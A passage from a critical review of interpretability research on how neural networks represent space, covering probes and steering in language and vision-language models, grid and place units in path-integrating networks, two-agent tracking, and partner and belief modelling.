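The way An and colleagues made the relation puzzles implies a baseline score that they don't report. They placed each new object one step in a random direction from a randomly chosen earlier one. If every earlier object was equally likely to be chosen, the last object is on average about 2.8 steps from the first in puzzles of 3 to 10 statements. Because the steps are independent, the statement that places the last object accounts for about 1/2.8, or 0.36, of the variance in its position relative to the first. The probe's score of 0.37 is barely higher, and its scores for the Chinese and Arabic versions (0.24 and 0.26) are lower.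 These probes therefore give no evidence that Qwen combined the statements, although its accuracy of 49% suggests that it sometimes did.

A model's probe scores can differ greatly from its performance. Llama-3-8B's R² in English was 0.38 for relations and 0.39 for programs, much like Qwen's, but it answered only 4% and 2% of those puzzles correctly. Accuracy so far below chance suggests trouble with the answer format, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the model could reason about space.

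There is some evidence that Qwen uses positions when it runs the programs. An and colleagues patched in activations from a run with one operation reversed, such as "move right" instead of "move left". This shifted the output towards the altered program's answer, most strongly when they patched layers 14 to 18 and very little when they patched the final layers. They presumably did not patch the last token, which would already hold the answer in the final layers.

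They also used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large learned set. Only 12–18% of the spatial features were shared between types of puzzle. An and colleagues conclude that the model's spatial representations are fragmented, unlike a cognitive map that serves many tasks. The true overlap may be higher, because they trained a separate autoencoder for each type of puzzle, and two autoencoders can divide the same information into different features.

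Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on programs and by 29% on headings. The 29% must be a relative fall, from about 28% to 20%, because accuracy on headings never exceeded 28%. Both scores are near chance, so the drop is weak evidence that the model was using a representation of its heading, especially since the probes found none.

An and colleagues also call the representations transient, because the probe scores fall sharply in the last layers of the tuned Qwen model. This decline matters less for the question of format, since the model may no longer need a position once it has an answer. The decline may also not be general, since scores for the untuned Qwen model peaked at a much later layer.

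These results are compatible with the clear directions in Llama-3.2-3B, because a model can have such a direction for a relation it has just read and still be poor at adding several relations together. But if the directions were axes of a shared space, adding relations should be easy, and models of this size do it unreliably.

### Spatial IDs on object words

A picture shows object positions directly. In a vision–language model, a vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. These vectors enter a language model ahead of the question's tokens. To answer "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the model has to connect the words "dog" and "cat" with two regions of the picture.

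Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced this connection by running a model on a picture and its mirror image and swapping some of the activations between the two runs. Swapping the activations for the image patches affected the answer only in early layers, and swapping those for all the text tokens affected it in later ones. Swapping only those for the object words had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. The activations for a word such as "dog" apparently encode the dog's position in the picture there.

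To isolate this information, they placed images of objects on a 4×4 grid over random backgrounds. For each object o they recorded h(o, i, j), the activation of the object's word when the object was in cell (i, j), and subtracted h̄(o), the average for that object over all 16 cells. This removes most of what the activation contains about the object itself. Averaging the remainders over all objects gives what they call a spatial ID for the cell:

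Δ(i, j) = average over o of [h(o, i, j) − h̄(o)]

They then averaged the differences between IDs along the rows to get a horizontal direction, and along the columns to get a vertical one. Plotted along these two directions, the IDs in the middle layers form a rough grid. Similar IDs appear when the question is only whether the objects are in the picture, so the model seems to attach positions to words even when it isn't asked where the objects are.

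Kang and colleagues tested steering on photographs in which one object was to the left or right of another. At the object's word, they added the ID for a cell on one side of the picture and subtracted the ID for its mirror-image cell. An answer counted as reversed if steering changed whether the correct word or its opposite was more likely. Across 11 models, steering reversed a median of 64.6% of answers (a figure caption gives 64.4%). Random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%.

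The noise control is essential because the vectors are very long. Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the activation it was added to. They argue that subtracting the opposite ID restores the usual length, but IDs for opposite sides of a picture differ greatly, so the combined change is still large. It probably pushes the activation far outside its normal range, which would explain why even noise reversed almost a third of the answers. The reported comparison also favours the IDs somewhat, because it uses the layers where they worked best. Even so, the difference between the IDs and noise is too large to attribute to disruption alone.

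When LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B gave wrong answers about photographs with no vectors added, the positions decoded from their object words also tended to be wrong, as expected if later layers rely on those positions.

Part of the grid comes from the design of the models. Vision encoders are built to mark each patch with its position in the picture, and Kang and colleagues argue that the language model copies this mark to the object's word. In three models, a linear function of the position marks reproduced the IDs with an R² between 0.85 and 0.90 on the data used to fit it. As with the Sokoban network's memory, the spatial arrangement was available before the model learned to use it.

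### Two sources of order

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, asked whether the vision encoder supplies all the position information or the language model also computes some of it. "Binding" here means connecting an object with its properties and place. In their simplest task, a picture shows three coloured squares in a row, and the model must name the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one.

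The first experiment replaced the activation at the last token of the question with the activation from a run that had different colours and asked about the opposite direction. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching had no effect up to layer 19. When layers 20 to 22 were patched, the model named the colour in the original picture at the place the other question asked about. From layer 23 on, it named the colour from the other picture. So the model first determines which place the question asks about and then looks up the colour there.

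To find where the information about place comes from, Cui and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each image token covering a square as left, middle or right. On the empty background, the probes' predictions formed vertical strips, with the areas above and below the left square also classified as "left". They then swapped the left and right parts of the image tokens, using a second picture chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the information about order changed. Swapping the whole strips reliably changed the model's answer as soon as the tokens entered the language model, but swapping only the squares' tokens did not. The vision encoder therefore supplies the order of the squares and spreads it over the background.

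Removing this information revealed the language model's contribution. They replaced each square's vector with one from a picture showing only a square of that colour in the centre, and the background vectors with those from an empty picture. Qwen's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Exchanging just the squares' tokens now changed the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. The language model had evidently built its own record of the order in those layers, on the squares' tokens.

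Cui and colleagues describe the encoder's contribution as dominant and the language model's as a backup, which fits four of the five models they tested. The exception is Pixtral-12B, where the language model seems to construct the order itself with little help from the encoder. Pixtral-12B answered only 55% of the original questions about squares correctly.

The encoder and the language model also hold different kinds of information. Cui and colleagues shifted the row of squares so that the same spot in the picture held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in another. They then exchanged strips so that a model using order would name the square at the far end of the row, while a model using position in the picture would name the middle one. With the encoder's information, both answers received substantial probability. With only the language model's own information, nearly all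 the probability went to the answer based on order. This backup information therefore records something like "first, second, third" rather than coordinates or a label for one side of the picture, so it preserves which object is further left but not the distances between objects.

In another experiment, they added the probes' directions to every image token in photographs the models had got wrong. With the best strength chosen separately for each photograph, this corrected 40% of failures in Gemma-3-4B and 54% in Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. When they chose the strength on some failures and tested it on others, the correction rate fell to 22–38%, in tests of only 21 to 41 failures. The gains are hard to explain as movement on a map, because adding the same vector everywhere would move every object by the same amount and leave the relations between them unchanged.

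### Axis or label?

Opposite directions for "left" and "right" don't prove that a model has an axis, since it might also give "hot" and "cold" opposite directions. A resemblance between "above and right" and the sum of "above" and "right" doesn't prove it either, since a phrase that contains both words could activate both labels.

If a vector encodes position along an axis, the effect of adding it should depend on the distances between objects. Suppose a door, a lamp and a window stand 0, 1 and 3 metres along a wall, measured from left to right. Adding a vector worth one metre to the lamp's representation should move the lamp closer to the window but leave it between the door and the window. Adding a vector worth three metres should put it to the right of both. If the vector were only a label for "right", increasing its strength would push every answer towards "right", regardless of where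 the door and the window were.

Three tests follow from this example. In graded steering, a larger change should move the object further, so that an answer switches when the object passes another one. Distances between objects in the scene should correspond to distances in the activations, or at least affect how strong a change is needed. And, as on any map, moving one object should consistently change its relations to all the unedited ones. The four studies ran them to very different extents:

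| Study | Graded steering | Distances between objects | Relations to unedited objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tehenan and colleagues (text) | No; scored only whether the model named the intended direction | No; excluded distance from their definition of a spatial model | No |
| An and colleagues (text) | No | No | No |
| Kang and colleagues (images) | Yes, with IDs from successive cells | In part, through questions about "near" and "far" | In part, one kind of question at a time |
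| Cui and colleagues (images) | Varied the strength, but only to correct errors | No; kept the spacing equal | No; tested order against position in the picture |

When Kang and colleagues used IDs from cells further to the right, the models were more likely to answer "right". A stronger label could have the same effect, but a label for "left" or "right" cannot explain the results for their other questions, where the correct answer depends on where the other objects are. Moving the first object to the right made "far" more likely and "near" less likely when the second object was on the left, and had the opposite effect when the second object was on the right. Moving an object toward the space between two others also made the model more likely to answer that it was between them. Kang and colleagues did not report whether a single edit changed several such answers consistently.

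In LLaVA, horizontal IDs had no effect on answers about "above" and "below", as expected if the model represents the two axes separately. In Qwen2-VL-2B, however, Cui and colleagues found that directions from a horizontal probe corrected 33% of failures on vertical questions, almost as many as the 35% corrected by a vertical probe. They suggest that both probes pick up a shared code for "first" and "second". Both findings could be true, because the first concerns object words and the second concerns image tokens in a different model.

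If the IDs are axes, they represent positions in the picture rather than in the room. Kang and colleagues found that IDs for different heights also changed LLaVA's answers about "front" and "behind", although their paper is inconsistent about which one goes with "above". A flat picture has no depth axis, so a model has to infer depth from other cues. Some models do hold usable information about depth. In Qwen2-VL-2B, Cui and colleagues corrected 76% of failures on "in front" and "behind" using directions trained on those relations, compared with 27% using random directions.

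The evidence for axes is therefore moderately good for pictures but weak for text. In text, separate labels would explain the successful steering in Llama-3.2-3B at least as well as axes would. They would also better explain the failure with "behind", because some labels could work better than others.

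## Units and population activity that track one agent or two

Agents move, unlike a lamp in a described room, so a network that represents an agent's position has to keep updating that representation. Researchers study this with methods borrowed from neuroscience, where scientists record neurons while an animal explores and look for cells whose activity depends on the animal's location. The equivalent of a neuron in a network is a unit, which supplies one entry of the activation.

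### Updating a position from movement

Path integration means updating an estimate of position from successive speeds and directions, as a person might when crossing a dark room. If z(t) is the position at time t, v(t) the speed, θ(t) the direction and Δt the length of a time step, then

z(t+1) = z(t) + v(t)Δt · (cos θ(t), sin θ(t))

Each estimate builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. The blind navigation agents received their position at every step, but a path-integrating network receives only its starting position and its movements. It usually has a recurrent layer whose activation r changes according to

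r(t+1) = σ(W_rec r(t) + W_in u(t))

where u(t) contains the speed and direction, W_rec and W_in are learned weights, and σ is a simple function such as one that sets negative values to zero. An output layer then reads the position from r.

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to track their position in two-dimensional arenas. Some units came to resemble grid cells and border cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region connected to the hippocampus. Grid cells fire at many places that form a regular lattice, and border cells fire along walls. Other units were active in parallel stripes across the arena. Cueva and Wei suggested that these patterns of activity may be a natural way for a recurrent circuit to represent space efficiently.

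### Rate maps and tuning scores

A rate map is a plot of one unit's average activity at each location. Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Not so griddy*, made rate maps by running a network on 1,000 paths through a square arena 2.2 metres wide. They divided the arena into 20 × 20 bins and averaged each unit's activation over all visits to each bin. Researchers often smooth such maps, but Redman and colleagues did not, so that smoothing could not influence the patterns they found.

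They then scored each map for three patterns. For the grid score, they shifted the map over itself and recorded how well it matched at each shift, which produces a second map called an autocorrelogram. A triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60° or 120°, but not after one of 30°, 90° or 150°. If c₆₀ is the correlation between the autocorrelogram and a copy turned by 60°, and so on, then

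grid score = ½(c₆₀ + c₁₂₀) − ⅓(c₃₀ + c₉₀ + c₁₅₀)

A square lattice gets a low grid score because it matches itself when rotated by 90°. The border score is (c − d)/(c + d), where c is the largest fraction of any single wall covered by the unit's activity and d is the activity's average distance from the nearest wall. It approaches 1 for a thin strip along a whole wall and is −1 for a patch that touches no wall. Redman and colleagues found no existing score for bands, so they used the highest correlation between the unit's rate map and any of a set of striped patterns.

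A more general measure, spatial information, applies to any pattern:

SI = Σ p(x) · (X(x)/X̄) · log₂(X(x)/X̄)

Here X(x) is the unit's average activity in bin x, X̄ is its average over the arena, and p(x) is the share of time the agent spends in the bin. A unit scores 0 bits if it is equally active everywhere, and 2 bits if it is active in only one of four equally visited quarters.

The number of "grid cells" in a network depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), 58 units had a grid score above 0.3, but 542 had periodic activity when the threshold was 0.1. When the model was retrained ten times, an average of 30 units scored above 0.3, with a standard deviation of 19.

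Averaging a unit's activity over visits can also hide what it responds to, so *Navigation task and action space* (2022) describes a separate map for each of six directions the agent could face. A unit counted as a place cell only if it was active in the same place on all six maps. A unit that fails this test may have an egocentric code, such as one for how far away a landmark is and which side it is on.

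### Where the grids come from

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews a long dispute over whether networks develop grid units merely because they have to track position. If they do, grids would seem to be a natural solution to path integration. Dorrell and Whittington note that Cueva and Wei's grids were often square rather than hexagonal. At about the same time, Banino and colleagues found somewhat grid-like units in a larger navigating agent, but Sorscher and colleagues later raised the concern that these were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

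Sorscher and colleagues obtained clearer hexagonal grids by training the network to reproduce the activity of a set of artificial place cells instead of outputting coordinates. Each target was a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump of activity minus a wider one, which leaves a peak with a dip around it. Subtracting the wider bump removes the slowest variation across the arena, so patterns of one spacing dominate the targets. A network that has to compress the targets will emphasise that spacing, and if its activity cannot be negative, hexagonal patterns result.

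Hexagonal maps can form without path integration. Dordek and colleagues had already produced them from the same kind of target using PCA restricted to non-negative values, with no moving agent. The hexagons therefore reflect the targets and the non-negativity constraint more than how a network updates a position.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete criticised this line of work partly because grids appeared only for finely tuned settings, and several rounds of replies followed. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider fine-tuning fatal, since the brain could use those settings. They are more troubled by the training targets, because plain Gaussian bumps fit recorded place cells better than differences of Gaussians do, and many realistic targets produce no grids in these models. A public reviewer of their paper objected that modellers who adjust the settings until grids appear cannot also use the grids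 as evidence of what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington replied that such a model is correct only within its range of settings, and that modellers should report how their results vary with those settings. The reviewer seems right about function, because someone who searches for grids will tend to find them whether or not the task favours them.

Path integration seems to explain how grid units relate to each other. Without it, the lattices in these models fall into two groups, rotated 30° from each other. Real grid cells form modules, whose cells share one lattice and differ only in its shift. Adding path integration to the models aligns their lattices in the same way, because shifted copies of one lattice make the agent's position simple to update. When an agent moves ten centimetres north, activity should move from each active unit to the unit whose lattice lies ten centimetres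 further north, wherever the agent is in the arena. This is equivariance, which a map-like format requires for each object. Aligned grid units are therefore better evidence about format than a high grid score on one unit.

The grid units may still not update the network's estimate of position. Schøyen and colleagues, and separately Pettersen and colleagues, found that standard recurrent networks could path-integrate without grid units and that band-like units seemed to do the integration. According to Chu and colleagues, the network splits the two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional ones, and the bands come from tracking movement along a single direction. Dorrell and Whittington point out that this differs from the leading models of the brain, in which grid cells are essential to path integration.

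Spatial units can also develop without position targets. In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) built a model that extracts slowly changing features from what a simulated animal sees, then recodes them so that few units are active at once. The animal's movement alone determined whether the model developed place cells, head-direction cells or cells tuned to a view. *Time Makes Space* (2024) describes a network that encoded a continuous stream of sensory experience. About 10% of its hidden units were active, and about 80% of those had spatial information above 5, compared with 0.29 for its inputs. The network in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* developed both grid-like and place-like units by predicting its next sensory observation. All these networks received sensory input that depended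 on location, so such input may be enough to produce spatial units.

### Spatial units without spatial training

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial units in networks built to recognise objects in photographs. They placed a virtual camera at 289 locations in a square area of a simulated laboratory and took 24 views from each. They fed the views to several networks, including the convolutional network VGG-16 and a vision transformer.

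Linear probes trained on 30% of the locations could estimate the camera's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall at the other locations with much smaller errors than guessing, even when the networks had random weights. Many units, including some in the untrained networks, met standard criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, though most responded to a mixture of variables.

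Luo and colleagues then excluded the units with the strongest spatial tuning and retrained the probes on the rest. Accuracy barely changed, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest weights in the original probes reduced accuracy more, but the remaining units still carried usable information. They concluded that spatial cell types are inevitable in complex networks and superfluous to spatial cognition.

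Rate maps alone are weak evidence that a network has a spatial map, because spatially tuned units appear even in networks with random weights. A camera's views from neighbouring locations are similar, and random weights preserve much of this similarity, so some units will be active mainly in one part of the room. Their tuning reflects how the input already varies with location.

The evidence that these cell types are superfluous is weaker. Luo and colleagues retrained their probes after each exclusion, which showed that information about location is spread over many units. It did not show which units a network would need to navigate, since these networks never navigate. A public reviewer of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* makes the same point, and adds that the units were less sharply tuned than place cells in the brain and that some apparent border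 cells may respond to a wall seen from a particular angle. Another reviewer notes that spatial cells in rodents persist in the dark, which a purely visual account would not predict. The study also left out grid cells. Luo and colleagues reply that they offer the networks as a null hypothesis that any claim about special spatial cells should have to beat, not as a model of the brain.

This explanation is less likely to apply to a path-integrating network, because its inputs, speed and direction, do not reveal where the agent is. But even a recurrent network with random weights may retain traces of the agent's starting position and recent movements, especially on short paths. Its units could then have uneven rate maps without any training. An untrained recurrent network is therefore a useful baseline for tuning scores, as it is for probes.

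### Two agents in one network

Redman and colleagues adapted Sorscher's network to follow two agents moving through the same arena. It has 4,096 recurrent units and 512 outputs, each of which imitates a place cell. They made four changes:

- *Inputs.* The network receives two speeds and two directions at each step.
- *Targets.* Each output's target is its response to the first agent's position plus its response to the second's.
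- *Decoding.* They take the preferred locations of the six most active outputs and divide them into two groups with k-means clustering, which puts nearby points together. The centre of each group is the estimated position of one agent.
- *Weights.* They relaxed the penalty on large recurrent weights, expecting the harder task to need more capacity.

The sum preserves both positions because place cells respond to separate regions, so two agents far apart produce two separate bumps of activity. Adding coordinates would have lost the individual positions, since agents at 0 and 2 metres have the same total as two agents at 1 metre. Redman and colleagues modelled the targets partly on social place cells, hippocampal neurons that respond to the location of another animal. They made every output respond to both agents because recordings had found many neurons that do. They acknowledge that this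 complete mixing is almost certainly an oversimplification.

Five networks were trained to track one agent and five to track two. On nearly half of 5,000 test paths, the two-agent networks had an error below 0.10 metres, the threshold for success in earlier work. This error combines the errors for both agents, so an error of 0.07 metres for each is just small enough to pass. The two-agent networks remained accurate when the agents stayed close to each other, and they could also track a single agent with an error below 0.10 metres.

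Networks trained on one agent did much worse with two, with an error of about 1.0 metre. That figure means little by itself, because Redman and colleagues supplied the second agent's inputs through a copy of the first agent's input weights. The recurrent layer therefore received only the sum of the two agents' movements, and no network could recover two separate paths from that sum. After ten further rounds of training on two agents, the error fell substantially if all the weights could change, although it stayed above that of networks trained on two agents from the start. The error remained high if the recurrent weights were fixed, so the recurrent connections learned for one agent were evidently not enough for two.

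Nothing in the training indicates which agent is the network itself. The summed targets stay the same if the agents swap places, and the decoder matches its two estimates to the agents in whichever order gives the smaller error. Rate maps were nearly identical whether they were based on the first agent's position or the second's. The targets required each output to respond to both agents in the same way, so this similarity is weak evidence that the network places both agents in shared coordinates.

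The set-up may even leave out information the network needs. According to the equations, the network's starting activation comes from the summed place-cell activity, which shows where the two agents are but not which is which. Suppose one agent starts in the west and the other in the east, and the movement inputs are then north for agent 1 and south for agent 2. The network cannot determine whether the western agent went north or south unless the movements rule out one of the two pairings, for example because it would take an agent through a wall. This could account for some of the larger errors.

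The study shows that a network can track two positions, but not that it distinguishes self from other. Its representation of the positions is also not an emergent world model in Li and colleagues' sense, because the network was trained to output them.

### Weaker grids and the effects of removing units

Networks trained on two agents had lower grid scores than those trained on one, and higher border and band scores. Many of their most grid-like units had honeycomb patterns instead of separate peaks. Redman and colleagues checked whether the difference came from having fewer units per agent, but single-agent networks half the size did not develop the same patterns. The results changed little when they made the rate maps with only one agent present, and the lower grid and higher border scores remained when they restored the stronger weight penalty.

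To find out which units matter, they removed between 5% and 25% of the recurrent units, starting with those that scored highest for one pattern. They compared the resulting errors with those from ten random removals per network. In the single-agent networks, removing border or band units did more damage than random removal at every removal size (p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷). That is the lowest p-value the test can give when comparing five results with 50, so every targeted removal must have been worse than every random one. Removing grid units also did significantly more damage than random removal, except at 5%.

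The two-agent networks behaved differently. This table gives the p-values for the hypothesis that a targeted removal does more damage than a random one:

| Units removed first | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grid scores | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Highest border scores | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.90 |
| Highest band scores | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
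| Most information about relative position | 0.0013 | 0.0006 | 0.0068 | 0.0005 | 0.0022 |

The values near 1 for grid units suggest that removing these units did, if anything, less damage than removing random ones. Three of the ten values for border and band units are below 0.05, but they follow no consistent pattern as more units are removed. Redman and colleagues infer that the two-agent networks have a more distributed and robust representation. Another explanation, suggested by the last row, is that scores designed for one agent miss the units that matter most for two.

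### Close together, or in the same corner?

Redman and colleagues made rate maps of relative position, plotting each unit's activity against the differences between the two agents' coordinates (x₁ − x₂ and y₁ − y₂) instead of one agent's location. They found no grids in these maps. Most units carried little information about relative position, but a minority carried a lot, and many of these were most active when the agents were close together. Redman and colleagues conclude that the network encodes relative position efficiently and relies on it.

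The removal experiment is good evidence that the network needs these units, but it is less clear that they encode relative position. Some units with high border scores were active only when the agents were as far apart as possible in one direction. In a square arena, two agents are that far apart only when they are at opposite walls, so a unit that responds to any agent at either wall would seem tuned to large separations.

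A similar problem affects units that are active when the agents are close. A unit might respond to an agent in the north-east corner but become strongly active only when two agents are there, because their effects add up. Its map of relative position would peak at zero, as would the map of a unit that signals closeness anywhere in the arena. To tell them apart, one could plot the unit's activity against the pair's location, using only the moments when the agents are close. A unit that signals closeness should respond throughout the arena.

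If a network represents both agents in the same coordinates, a later layer can compute their relative position by subtraction. Units that respond whenever the agents are close together, wherever they are, would suggest that the network computes the relation explicitly. Such units could occur in a network with a map or in one that stores a separate record of how the agents are related.

### Looking for a torus

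A rate map describes a single unit. The activity of the whole population at one moment is a point in activation space, and these points trace out a shape as the agent moves around. In a module of grid cells, activity returns to the same pattern when the agent travels one lattice spacing in either of two independent directions. The shape therefore closes on itself in two directions, forming a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

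Persistent homology is a method for detecting such shapes. The researcher places a ball around every point and gradually enlarges the balls, noting when loops and cavities form and when they fill in. Loops and cavities that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably belong to the shape, while short-lived ones are more likely to be noise. A torus has two independent loops and one cavity. Before applying this method, Redman and colleagues reduced the activations to ten dimensions, chosen for how well they predict the agents' positions. The single-agent networks had features consistent with a torus, while the two-agent networks did not clearly have them.

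They suggest from this that the two-agent networks lack the toroidal attractor of single-agent networks. An attractor is a set of activity patterns to which a network returns after a small disturbance. Finding activity that forms a torus does not show that an attractor exists, because the network could produce that shape without returning to it when disturbed. A direct test would push the activity off the torus and check whether it came back.

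The two-dimensional torus would also be missing if a network kept a separate torus for each agent. Two agents have four coordinates between them, so the network's activity would lie on a four-dimensional torus, which has four independent loops and would not resemble the two-dimensional one that Redman and colleagues used for comparison. The lower grid scores are better evidence that the two-agent networks do something else.

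The result also doesn't count against a map-like format. If a network stored a position (x, y) as xu + yv, with fixed directions u and v, its activity would form a flat sheet with no loops. A torus is evidence of a repeating code for space, which is only one way of storing coordinates.

### Separate streams for self and partner

In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a network that distinguishes an agent's own position from its partner's. The network is part of a system in which agents search a maze for a hidden target and exchange short messages. It receives the agent's movements and the partner's movements in separate streams, and it is trained to predict both agents' future locations and the distance between them.

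Fang and colleagues examined single units when only the agent moved, only the partner moved, both moved or neither did. This comparison helps because agents that search a maze together may move in related ways, so a unit that tracks one could seem to track the other. Some units were tuned to the agent's own location, some to the partner's and some to both. Some units responded to particular distances between the two. Units tuned to one agent's location carried little information about the other's. Fang and colleagues describe the partner-tuned units as artificial social place cells that emerge "spontaneously" from the need to predict a partner.

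The design supplies much of this distinction, as a comparison with the two-agent networks makes clear:

| | Redman and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Movement inputs | Both agents' movements enter one recurrent layer | A separate stream for each agent |
| Position targets | One set, summed over both agents | One for the agent and one for the partner |
| Distance between agents | Not a target | A target with its own output |
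| Units' responses to the two agents | Nearly identical | Separate for many units |

A network that has to report two agents' positions separately must encode them distinguishably, but it could do so with units that all respond to both agents in different proportions. Many units specialised even though the task did not require it. However, the separate input streams make specialisation easy to learn, so a network with one mixed input would be a stronger test of whether prediction alone produces it.

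It is also unclear whether the partner-tuned units are allocentric. Fang and colleagues say that the units encode the partner's location "within the observer's reference frame". If only the partner moves, a unit tuned to one spot in the maze can have the same rate map as a unit tuned to one spot relative to the observer. If the observer moves too, the rate maps differ, because only the second unit's active region moves with the observer.

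Fang and colleagues also found that removing 20 distance-tuned units made the network's distance predictions significantly worse than removing 20 random units did. Removing partner-tuned units from the recurrent layer impaired the network's predictions of position. The network therefore uses these units for the outputs it was trained to produce. Removing the whole module from the full system made the agents less efficient and worse at working together. But the designers had built the module's distance estimates into the reward for keeping teammates apart, so this result only confirms that the system relies on the module as designed.

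The system has a second recurrent network that tracks only the agent's own position, and some of its units have hexagonal rate maps. Fang and colleagues say that these arose "without any explicit spatial supervision". But according to their methods section, they trained the network to predict the activity of artificial place and head-direction cells, calculated from the agent's true position and heading. This is a form of spatial supervision, and it leaves open the same question about targets as Sorscher's networks do. Fang and colleagues also report that grid scores rose during training as errors fell, and take this as evidence that the network uses the grids to track position. This is weak evidence, because many features of a network change as it improves.

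In both studies, "self" and "other" are at most labels for inputs of the same kind. Swapping Fang and colleagues' two streams and their targets before training should produce the same solution with the names reversed. An animal has better information about its own movements than about a companion's, because it can feel its own but has to watch the companion's. Redman and colleagues left out noise that would model this difference, and they predict that adding it to one agent's movements would make the representations more like those of a single-agent network. A network trained with that noise could learn to treat the two agents differently without being told which one is "self".

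## Other agents' abilities, beliefs and viewpoints

The networks that tracked two moving agents received both agents' movements as input. An agent's skills, beliefs and view of a scene are harder to track, because an observer usually has to infer them from what the agent does and what it could see. They also need not be spatial. Activations that arrange cooks by how fast they chop, for example, are map-like only by analogy. But a belief about where a key is, or a judgement about which side of someone a chair is on, is spatial, and a network could represent either with coordinates.

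### A partner's speed at two jobs

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to play Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents make soup together in a small kitchen. The two jobs are preparing the ingredients and serving the soup. The networks were rewarded based on the soup and were not trained to describe their partners.

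Partners differ in how many time steps they wait between actions on each job. For example, a partner that waits 1 step when preparing and 9 when serving prepares quickly but serves very slowly. The possible waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps in training, and 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. The trained agent never receives these numbers, but it has an extra action that sets its partner's job, so it benefits from working out which job the partner does faster. Mon-Williams and colleagues fixed the agent's own wait at 2 steps because faster agents learned to ignore their partners.

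Across five kitchen layouts, agents trained with many partners made more soup than agents without a memory or agents trained with a single partner. They also gave each partner more time on the job it did faster.

Mon-Williams and colleagues ran the agents with 46 partners in all five layouts, 20 times each. They trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's recurrent memory, averaged from the start of the episode to a given step. At the first step, these probes did no better than probes trained on random vectors. Accuracy rose as the agent gained experience of its partner. It rose most in agents trained with many partners, less in agents trained with one, and least in agents trained with many partners but unable to assign jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model their partners when they can influence what their partners do.

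The middle result complicates this conclusion. An agent trained with one partner had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet its memory contained more information about their speeds than the memory of an agent that had met many partners but could not assign them jobs. Some information about speed probably enters the memory incidentally, because a slow partner moves less often, which changes what the agent observes. The single-partner agent is therefore a more useful baseline than random vectors. The agents that could not assign jobs also had different evidence, because their partners apparently changed jobs halfway through an episode, so these agents would have seen only one of the two speeds during the first half.

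The test data were not very demanding either. A probe was trained on 16 of each partner's 20 runs and tested on the other 4, so it could learn to identify each of the 46 partners and reproduce that partner's speeds. Testing it on partners left out of training would show whether the memory represents speeds on a common scale.

Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner halfway through some episodes, from one fast at preparing to one fast at serving, but did not intervene on the agent's memory. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent moved its new partner to the other job. The agent clearly adapts, and agents without memory did poorly, which suggests that it needs its memory to adapt. However, it may not use the particular information that the probe reads. As future work, they propose starting an agent with the memory from an earlier episode with the same partner. Copying in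 a memory from an episode with a different partner would be more revealing, because the agent should then start by giving its partner the wrong job.

The paper also shows the memories as points in two-dimensional plots, coloured by the difference between the partner's two speeds. The colours are well ordered for agents trained with many partners and less so for the others. These plots are weak evidence of format. They were made with UMAP, which arranges points in two dimensions so that neighbours in activation space tend to remain neighbours, and it produces a flat picture whatever the original arrangement was. Similar partners lead to similar episodes, so their memories would probably be neighbours even if the network stored no speeds. The colouring also combines the two speeds into one number, so an agent that only remembered "better at serving" could produce much the same picture as one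 that stored both.

In a final experiment, agents received information only about their own square and what they were holding, not about their partner's position or actions. Those trained with partners of varying competence made 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The agents trained with varied partners could therefore cope with different partners, but an agent could do that by reacting to the soup's progress, without representing the partner separately.

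### Probes for true and outdated beliefs

To test whether a probe detects an agent's belief, researchers need stories in which the belief is false. When the belief is true, a probe that predicts the facts would give the same answers.

In 2024, Zhu, Zhang and Wang used linear probes to decode the beliefs of different agents from a language model's activations. According to *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), intervening on these representations substantially changed the model's performance on questions about mental states.

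Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended the approach to models that take video as well as text. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 pairs of videos and descriptions in which two agents move among three rooms on a 10×7 grid. Agents cannot see through closed doors. Each story has two versions, one in which the protagonist ends up with a true belief and one in which the belief is false.

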